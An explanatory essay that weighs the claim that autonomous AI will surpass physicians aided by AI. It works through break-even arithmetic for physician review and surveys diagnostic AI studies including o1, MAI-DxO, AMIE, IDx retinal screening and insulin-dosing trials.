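Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser on health policy, thinks AI can already conduct the interview as well as a physician, or better. So do his three co-authors: Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the online clinic Curai Health. Emanuel used to dismiss such ideas. At conferences in the 2010s, Vinod Khosla would tell him that AI would do 85% of physicians' work by 2035, and Emanuel would reply that the work was too complex, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

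*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* claims that generative AI rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, establishing a differential diagnosis, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The paper predicts that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who depend on it may lose skill. It also claims that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, AI alone is better than physicians and AI together. It concludes that autonomous AI will probably be ready for real clinical use in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

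The boldest claim is that adding a physician can make AI's decisions less accurate, since most people assume that a second reviewer can only help. In an interview reported by Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who corrects it has many more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one.

Suppose a physician reviews 10,000 AI decisions, catches 80% of the AI's errors, and replaces 0.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

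| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 45 | 245 |
| 99% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 8 | 50 | 52 |

The same careful physician removes three quarters of the errors in the top row and multiplies them by five in the bottom row. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects and w the share of its correct answers that she spoils, her review reduces errors only when

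e × c > (1 − e) × w, which is the same as e > w ÷ (w + c).

For this physician, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 0.6%, so Emanuel's reasoning holds if the AI is accurate enough. But an AI that is right 90% of the time might be far better than she is alone, and in this example her review would still remove most of its errors. The result depends on how selectively she overrides the AI, which researchers have to measure. The four authors rely for this on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, only some of which were medical. Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, although catching one fatal overdose could outweigh 50 unnecessary blood tests.

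Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists caveats that proponents of AI deciding alone acknowledge: most of the evidence comes from simulated patients, LLMs are still unpredictable under adversarial testing, and a few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they also make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in that field.

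They are less even-handed about old studies. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. It is reasonable to expect newer models to do better, but researchers would need to repeat the tests, preferably in a clinic, to show that they do.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the essay measures the wrong thing. He points out that hospitals spent decades improving their scores on measurable steps of care and learned that patients did not always benefit. Taking a full history, ordering the right test and following a guideline are all such steps. His objection is strongest for guideline-following, because a physician who departs from a guideline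 for a good reason usually can't get credit for it in the score.

Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing with real patients. He tells Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding it back. He is probably right that few hospitals will let an AI treat patients alone before they know who pays if it harms one. But until some do, his forecast for 2030 extrapolates from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same point on X, where he wrote that the superiority of AI "remains unproven".

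*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* argues against giving doctors the final say in every case, and two of its authors could profit from the change they predict. Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Vinod Khosla discloses in the essay that doctors supervise Curai's AI. The company therefore sells the hybrid care that he expects AI alone to surpass, and it could presumably save money if regulators let it use fewer doctors. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason for someone without a stake to repeat the literature review, because the authors chose which studies to set aside.

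Robert Wachter, whose "economy class" remark the essay attacks, agrees with much of it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will eventually turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, which many physicians had assumed only a person could do. He disagrees about the rest of a physician's work. He compares physicians to doormen, whom automatic doors were supposed to replace. Luxury buildings still employ doormen, who also take in packages and listen to residents' complaints.

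Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. The reply works only if AI would make fewer errors in the same clinics, and Emanuel admits to Southwick that nobody has a good count of physicians' errors for comparison. The two sides may also be arguing about different tasks. A hospital could keep physicians for the work Wachter values, such as telling a patient that he is dying, without letting them override the AI's diagnoses.

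### The chess analogy

The essay uses chess to illustrate where medicine may be heading. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. No unaided human has beaten a computer since 2005, according to Medical Economics, and by 2017 computers playing alone had become better than the best teams of humans and computers.

These dates fit poorly with the paper's claim that AI alone beats a human-AI team whenever it consistently beats the human. By that rule, the teams should have fallen behind around 2005, but they apparently stayed ahead for some years longer, perhaps as many as twelve. A physician who takes the analogy seriously could conclude that she and her AI will make the best team well into the 2030s. The analogy makes it plausible that AI alone will eventually outperform the team, but it doesn't support the predicted date.

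Medicine also differs from chess in ways that make progress slower. Chess players see the whole board, but the fact that decides a diagnosis may stay hidden until someone asks about it or presses on the patient's abdomen. Ana and Ben, who valued a tremor differently, would disagree about which treatment succeeded, whereas chess players agree about who won. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every loss without harming anyone. A medical AI can't practice on patients that way, and the consequences of a decision about Tomás's prostate may take 15 years to appear.

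The analogy with chess fits some medical tasks, such as adjusting insulin, better than it fits medicine as a whole. A person who changes her insulin dose tonight can measure the effect tomorrow morning, and nearly everyone agrees on what a dangerous glucose level is.

### Patients who have no physician

Many patients have no access to a physician, and an AI that is worse than a physician could still help them.

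Suppose 1,000 people in a rural district have a treatable disease. The local physicians have time to see 300 of them and diagnose 270 correctly, or 90%. An AI on a phone reaches 800 and diagnoses 600 correctly, or 75%, so it finds more than twice as many people who need treatment. But it also gives 200 sick people a wrong answer, and some of them may put off a trip to a distant hospital that they would otherwise have made. The harm from those delays has to be weighed against the benefit of reaching more people.

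The obvious worry is that poor people will be given AI instead of a doctor. In the Hindustan Times, Rajiva Gupta, a physician near Delhi, hopes that AI will extend primary care to places with few specialists. But he warns India not to offer AI alone to people who can't afford a doctor, and adds that systems tested in other countries may not suit Indian patients. The danger is real, even if the medical profession might be expected to warn of it. A government that can supply AI cheaply has less reason to train physicians or to pay them to work in poor districts, so the shortage that justified the AI could become permanent.

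Emanuel could answer that AI-only care won't be second-class if it turns out to be the best care. The rich would then want it too, and a poor patient would be worse off with an overworked physician who keeps overriding it. This answer depends on the forecast being right, and it covers only cognitive tasks. A patient whose phone correctly diagnoses appendicitis still needs a surgeon. Good AI could even increase the demand for clinicians by finding more people who need them. Gupta cites the physician Dhruv Khullar, who raises this possibility in *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

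Withholding the AI would not bring a physician to a district that has none. The access argument is persuasive when patients would otherwise go without care and someone has tested the AI on people like them. It doesn't apply to a city hospital that wants to replace the physicians it already has.

### Dividing the cases instead of checking every answer

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol proposed in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that physicians and AI should do separate work. Most hospitals that use AI for scans have the radiologist and the software look at the same images. Rajpurkar told *Radiology Today* that this often disappoints. Radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI, which is automation bias, and sometimes dismiss its correct findings, which he calls automation neglect.

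He would instead give AI and radiologists different types of cases or different parts of the workflow. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which the department sorts scans by complexity and clarity. The AI handles some, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

An invented example shows how letting the AI decide routine cases alone, and the physician decide unusual ones, could be more accurate than leaving every case to either. A department has 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The AI gets 90% of the routine cases right and 70% of the unusual ones, while the physician gets 85% and 80%.

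| Who decides | Routine cases correct (of 800) | Unusual cases correct (of 200) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 680 | 160 | 840 |
| AI alone | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| AI takes routine cases, physician takes unusual ones | 720 | 160 | 880 |

The AI is better than the physician overall, but dividing the cases between them is better still. Neither overrides the other, so the physician can't change the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and she has 200 cases to think about instead of 1,000. Emanuel and his co-authors compare AI alone with a physician who corrects it, so their argument against having the physician does not apply to this arrangement. They also concede that physicians sometimes do better on atypical cases, which is a reason to try it.

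The weak point of dividing the cases is that the table is only right if someone knows in advance which ones are unusual. If the department sends one in three cases of each kind to the wrong place, the total falls to 860 and the advantage over AI alone disappears. Software that sorts by its own confidence has to be well calibrated, especially on unusual cases, where it is most likely to be confidently wrong. If the AI is better at the unusual cases too, there is no reason to send any of them to the physician.

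The table leaves out training. Junior physicians learn what normal looks like from routine cases, and a department that gives all its routine cases to the AI may run short of people who can judge the hard cases. Hospitals will also need physicians who can work without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack, as Emanuel himself tells Southwick, and those physicians will need practice.

Rajpurkar does not think general-purpose AI is ready to take over whole categories of cases. "We're not there yet," he says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. He is waiting for systems that can do the range of work a senior medical resident does, and he suggests that independent bodies might certify them. Some much narrower software already decides cases on its own.

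### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of the vision loss, but patients often notice nothing until late. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye exams, which many people with diabetes don't get.

The company IDx built software to do the screening in a primary care clinic. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software analyzes the images for signs of more than mild disease. If it finds them, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back for another test in a year. No clinician reads the photographs before the patient gets the result, so the screening is autonomous.

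Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx, and his colleagues tested the company's diagnostic software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading center that used more detailed images. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA authorized it the same year, well before LLMs entered medicine.

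These figures are good but not superhuman. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software detects 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its positives are false alarms. Clinics can accept these errors because neither kind is usually disastrous. A false alarm leads to an eye exam that the patient should probably have had anyway. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's screening may still detect it in time in a patient the software missed, if they return.

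The main benefit of AI that decides alone may be that more patients get screened. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomized 164 young people with diabetes either to be offered an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or to arrange an exam with an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. The access argument therefore applies even in a rich country, where specialists were available but most patients did not get to one.

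### Adjusting insulin at home

A patient starting long-acting insulin usually begins with a low dose and raises it until her morning glucose reaches a target. The arithmetic is simple, but in ordinary care she may wait weeks between adjustments because she needs to reach someone at the clinic. Software can collect her readings and adjust the dose much more often.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues tested a voice-based AI for managing basal insulin in a randomized trial with 32 adults who had type 2 diabetes (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, 2023). Patients who used the AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days. The median with standard care was more than 56 days, because over half of that group had still not reached their optimal dose when the eight-week trial ended. Patients who used the AI also took their insulin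 as instructed more often (83% against 50%).

The difference is large, but 32 people are too few to reveal a rare harm such as a severe drop in blood glucose, and eight weeks is too short to show fewer strokes or amputations. The trial also compared frequent contact with infrequent contact, so a nurse who phoned every day and applied the same dosing rule might have done just as well, though few clinics could afford this.

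A trial by Unsworth and colleagues suggests that more sophisticated calculation adds little by itself. The trial, described in the 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, compared an AI that learned from each patient's history with an ordinary dose calculator. The analysis included 33 adults with type 1 diabetes, who used each tool for 12 weeks. The AI did not significantly increase the time that patients' glucose stayed in the target range. Patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. The AI's doses may have been no better, or patients may have changed them too often to benefit. Even without a physician in the loop, patients could still override the AI.

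UpDoc, the insulin program whose dosing rule a clinician sets in advance, received FDA clearance in 2025. Gupta notes in the Hindustan Times that it can withhold its advice or tell the patient to get help.

### Which tasks suit an AI that acts alone

Eye screening and insulin dosing are both narrow tasks, but they are not both low-risk, since too much insulin can kill. The eye software looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, and the insulin software adjusts one drug within limits that a clinician has set. Developers can test such software in most of the situations where it will be used, which they can't do for an AI that has to respond to any symptom a patient might mention.

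Insulin dosing and eye screening also give results that someone can check. Glucose readings show within days whether the insulin dose is working, and an eye specialist examines the patients the screening software refers. The software's negative results are harder to check, which is why the yearly retest matters. A differential diagnosis may never be checked, because patients might recover from a different illness than the one diagnosed, or go to another hospital if they feel worse.

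The final condition is that the patient can reach a clinician when the software cannot handle the case. This depends on the place as much as on the software. Telling a patient to see an eye specialist helps little in a district that has none, so the patients who most need AI because they lack access to doctors may be those for whom it is least safe to let it act alone.

By these standards, each of the five tasks in the *JAMA* essay is too broad to approve or reject as a whole. An autonomous AI is suited to adjusting insulin but not to deciding with Tomás whether to treat his cancer, though both are part of managing a chronic disease.

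## How accurate AI diagnosis is in tests and in clinics

Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors base their forecast on tests in which AI already does better than physicians. In most of these tests, the AI reads a case that someone else has written up. In harder ones, it has to decide what to ask and which medical tests to order. Few involve real patients who answer its questions. In a Boston clinic where an AI interviewed real patients, its plans were only about as good as the physicians'.

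### Diagnosis from a written record

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series on six kinds of task. The most realistic one used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text of the record at three points: at triage, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission to the hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

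| | Triage | After the emergency physician's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission, o1 led that physician by only two patients, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. The AI was therefore most useful when the least information was available, which is also when a second opinion could change the most. Rater bias toward the AI or the physicians is unlikely to explain the result, because the raters could rarely guess whether a list came from a human. But the raters gave the same quality score only 54% of the time, so diagnosis is partly a matter of judgment even for them.

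Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to a press release's claim that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He says the AI had only given second opinions on the diagnosis, and he is right that this is a different job. A physician who sees a patient with chest pain has to decide within minutes whether the patient can wait, and can decide this correctly without knowing the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point and call the emergency test a proof of concept.

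The AI's lead was much larger on management decisions than on diagnosis. On five management vignettes, the o1-preview model had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual references. The physicians had answered the same questions for an earlier study, and experts had written the scoring rubrics. Five cases are very few, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. On six diagnostic vignettes, o1-preview scored 97% and the physicians 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

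The results for "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions that are dangerous to overlook, matter more for safety than these averages. The researchers had lists of these diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. At triage, o1-preview typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. An AI can write a better differential diagnosis on average without being better at identifying patients who might die. The 2024 draft, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment, but the published title leaves out the word "superhuman".

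To check whether o1-preview had memorized the answers to 143 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Brodeur and colleagues compared cases published before the end of the model's training data with those published later. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Memorization may have helped a little, but it can't account for most of the score.

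Another system, MIRA, had to do more of the diagnostic work itself, by questioning a simulated patient and requesting procedures. Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, ran it on GPT-4o and o1-preview inside a simulated hospital record system. According to the tables that accompany *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases correctly, and ten physicians diagnosed 78.1%. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians.

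The cases covered only eight diagnoses, whereas emergency physicians have to consider hundreds. The simulated patient's answers also came from the discharge summary, which a clinician writes at the end of a hospital stay. By then the clinician usually knows the diagnosis and tends to record the symptoms that fit it. Real patients don't select their symptoms this way, so the simulation was probably easier than a real encounter for both MIRA and the physicians.

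### MAI-DxO and its simulated panel

When a case is written up, someone has already decided what to ask and which tests to run. Microsoft designed an evaluation that leaves those choices to the AI. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The AI starts with a two- or three-sentence description, for example of a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around one tonsil. At each turn, the AI can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

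A separate LLM, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied that the result was not available, which revealed that the player was on the wrong track. A third LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if a physician would treat the patient in much the same way for either diagnosis.

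Microsoft's player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It makes one LLM play a panel of five physicians:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favorite.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests.
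- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent.

The five debate until they agree on the next move.

Nori and colleagues also estimated the cost of each diagnosis. They charged $300 for a visit, which covered any number of questions in a row, plus the price of every test. An LLM matched each test to a billing code, and the prices came from the 2023 list of one large US health system. The total leaves out the patient's travel, the wait for results and the risk of an invasive test. It is good enough to penalize a doctor or AI system that orders every test, but it doesn't predict what a hospital would save.

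In one case, the panel helped diagnose a man who had drunk hand sanitizer while in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model identified a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the AI raised the possibility early on that he might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. Its question about hand sanitizer led him to admit drinking it, and the correct diagnosis cost $795.

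*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. It scored 80.3% on 325 emergency cases from a hospital database, and the physicians scored 46.8%. Microsoft estimates that the AI's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

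The physicians in the *Science* version could use reference materials, which makes their comparison with the AI fairer than the one in 2025. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists worked without search engines or other outside help and diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. The physicians in the *Science* version diagnosed 36.1% correctly, and the references probably explain part of the improvement, although the set of cases also changed. Even with references, the physicians got fewer than half as many cases right as the AI did.

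Most of the AI's score comes from the underlying LLM and not from the panel. The results for three LLMs on the journal cases, as reported in UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, were roughly these:

| LLM | Alone, with a short prompt | With the MAI-DxO panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
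| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower without the panel, so a hospital can't assume that switching to a newer model will improve diagnosis. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

### What these tests leave out

All of these tests present the case as text, after someone has examined the patient and decided which findings to record. In the Boston emergency test, o1's score rose from 67.1% to 72.4% after an emergency physician had assessed the patient, so part of its later accuracy depended on notes that an AI replacing the physician would not have. The physicians in the test also worked from text, and lost whatever they would have noticed at the bedside. Leaving out the examination makes the test a poor guide to practice, but doesn't clearly favor the AI or the physicians.

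**Missing and false information.** The Gatekeeper answers every specific question truthfully and in clinical language. The test results it makes up always fit the rest of the case, so it never returns a misleading blood test. Real patients forget when the pain started, and a man who has drunk hand sanitizer may deny it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that an AI with near-perfect scores on medical exam questions may do poorly on SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions about how far a new finding should change a diagnosis or plan. The Boston records were at least as untidy as real records, which is a good reason to give that small test more weight than the larger ones.

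*The New England Journal of Medicine* chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients are healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO raises false alarms. They also do not know whether its advantage extends to everyday conditions.

This matters because ordinary cases are much more common. Suppose that 20 of a clinic's next 1,000 patients have cases as puzzling as the journal's. If the AI keeps its lead of 47 percentage points on those 20, it will diagnose about nine more of them correctly than a physician would. But if it is just 2 points worse than the physician on the other 980, it will get about 20 more of them wrong, and the clinic will have fewer correct diagnoses overall. The AI was also well ahead on the emergency cases, which is reassuring, but those patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them.

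A generalist who sees one of the journal's cases would normally call a specialist, but neither version of the Microsoft study included specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. That depends on what care the patient would otherwise get, so the team is the right comparison in a teaching hospital. In a district with one overworked generalist, the comparison in *Science* is close to the real choice, and it strongly favors the AI.

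Three studies that seem to confirm one another on emergency patients all depend on the patients and practices of one academic hospital in Boston, Beth Israel Deaconess. MIRA's cases and Microsoft's emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database that the hospital supplies, and Brodeur and colleagues drew their 76 patients from the same hospital. Nobody can tell from these studies how well the AI would do in rural India, or even in a small hospital elsewhere in Massachusetts.

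### AMIE's interviews with actors and with patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, interviews people by text chat. Google has compared it with primary care physicians in consultations with actors playing patients. According to the tables in *Nature Medicine*, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 159 scenarios and a version of AMIE built on PaLM 2. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios and the physicians' in 66%. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, AMIE had the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the physicians. Liévin and colleagues (2026) used a version running on Gemini 1.5 Flash and followed simulated patients over several visits. Raters judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the physicians'.

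The physicians also had to use text chat, which was unfamiliar to them. They could not hear patients' voices or examine them, so the format favored the AI.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. The clinician could read the chat before seeing the patient as usual. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second.

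Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's answers. Of the 98 patients who completed both steps, 88 (90%) had a final diagnosis that was among AMIE's guesses, of which it was allowed up to seven. It was among the first three guesses for 75% of patients and was the first guess for 56%.

The relevant number depends on who acts on the list. A physician can use a list of seven possible diagnoses because she will examine the patient and rule most of them out. An AI that decides alone has to choose a treatment or a test, so 56% is closer to the relevant figure. But it is not a fair estimate of how an autonomous AI would perform, because AMIE had no test results or access to medical records and could not examine anyone.

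The final diagnoses are also less certain than they sound. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the problem went away by itself. In those cases, AMIE counted as right if it agreed with the clinician's presumed diagnosis. AMIE did slightly worse when a test had confirmed the diagnosis, though the difference was not significant.

To compare AMIE with the clinicians, the researchers gave eight physicians the diagnoses and plans from both, in the same format and without names. They also cut the two lists of diagnoses to the same length, which usually meant shortening AMIE's. Three of the physicians rated each case. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians knew more about each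 patient, which may have kept them from ordering tests for unlikely conditions.

The comparison did not fully separate AI from human performance, because many of the clinicians had read AMIE's chat. In questionnaires about 60 patients, clinicians reported looking at the chat or its summary for 44. In 25 of those 44 cases, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have improved some of the human plans.

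### The conditions behind the safety record

A physician watched every AMIE conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or asked to end it. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped. This is good evidence that AMIE does not often alarm or endanger patients like these, but weaker evidence about rare dangers. If one conversation in 50 were bad enough to stop, there would still be about a 13% chance of no stops in 100 conversations (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13).

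The supervisors corrected some mistakes. In one conversation, AMIE described an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it. In another, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. The final version of the study, which *The Lancet* published in October 2026, lists one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. A clinician also judged one exchange somewhat harmful because the mention of lymphoma might have made the patient anxious, Libnanews' *AMIE* reports. Without a supervisor, some of these errors might have remained uncorrected when the chat ended.

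The clinic also selected patients who were relatively safe to interview. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Participants had to speak English as their main language, have a single complaint and own a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Two people proved ineligible during the chat because they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had given when booking. An autonomous service would often meet such patients, with nobody there to redirect them.

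The study had no comparison group of similar patients who saw a clinician without chatting to AMIE first, so it can't show whether the chat led to better care. The researchers present it as a test of feasibility and safety, and a single group is reasonable for that purpose. Google's parent company paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, also helped lead the o1 study. He and Andrew Parsons argue that a clinician must take responsibility for each decision, and Rodman's view evidently doesn't come from doubting that AI can diagnose.

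Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed giving some cases to AI and others to physicians. In the study, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on but was unrelated to whether AMIE was right. The same is often true of physicians. A clinic therefore could not safely divide cases by how confident this version of AMIE was. It would have to sort them another way, such as by type of complaint.

### Harmful advice and misunderstood advice

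An AI can diagnose a patient correctly and still give dangerous advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which a primary care clinician had consulted a specialist. Experts rated how much each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would help or harm the patient. An LLM could fail by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that, across 31 LLMs, the advice had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

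The 22.2% is the worst result, not a typical one, and it measures potential harm because nobody acted on the advice. Physicians also leave out necessary tests. A greater concern for hospitals is that the LLMs' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on other AI and medical knowledge benchmarks, so the AI with the best exam results may not be the safest one to buy.

Newer systems may be much safer. In 2026, Google DeepMind tested its "AI co-clinician" on 98 primary care questions using an adapted version of NOHARM and found one critical error, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The questions were different, so the two error rates are not directly comparable. At one error in 98, a service that answered 10,000 such questions a day would make about 100 critical errors daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how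 many critical errors physicians would make on the same questions. In simulated video visits, experienced physicians were still better than the co-clinician at recognizing warning signs and conducting examinations.

An LLM's diagnoses may also be less accurate when patients consult it themselves. In an Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) asked members of the public to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, work out what might be wrong and decide where to seek help. Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they would normally use at home. The LLMs usually named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same LLMs did so far less often, and no more often than the other group. They left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several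 the LLM offered.

These LLMs are old by 2026 standards, but they already had most of the knowledge they needed, so a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily solve the problem. A model that is better at interviewing patients might solve it. AMIE asks its own questions and summarizes the answers for the patient to correct, and it did well with real patients who had no medical training. But those patients already had an appointment, so they did not have to choose what to do next. Nobody has yet shown that AMIE's patients would make good decisions if the chat were their only care.

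The evidence therefore supports the claim by Emanuel and his co-authors that AI can outperform physicians at defined reasoning tasks, at least when the physicians are generalists working alone from text. Whether AI can improve patients' health without a physician remains untested. None of these studies let an AI treat patients unsupervised or compared patients' health afterward, and in the Kenyan trial, better diagnoses did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Microsoft's next study will not answer the question either. Microsoft plans to have consenting patients use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care and to compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions, UA.News reports. This will test the AI on real patients, but the doctors' decisions will be the standard of comparison, and the study will again take place at Beth Israel Deaconess.

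## Whether a reviewing physician improves the AI's decisions

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that a physician who overrides a very accurate AI adds more errors than she removes. That depends on how selectively she overrides it. Several research groups have studied this, mostly with written cases or actors.

### The ratio a reviewer has to beat

Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Let f be the probability that the physician spoils a right answer by overriding it, and h the probability that she corrects a wrong one. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

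reviewed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

By the break-even rule from the earlier example, this is higher than a only if

h ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a).

The left side depends on the physician and the right side on the AI.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewing physician corrects 30% of its errors. If she also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, accuracy after review is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%, which is worse than the AI alone. If she corrects the same share of errors but changes only 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 91.2%.

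| AI's accuracy | Ratio of h to f that she has to beat | Right answers she can spoil before review does harm, if she corrects 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

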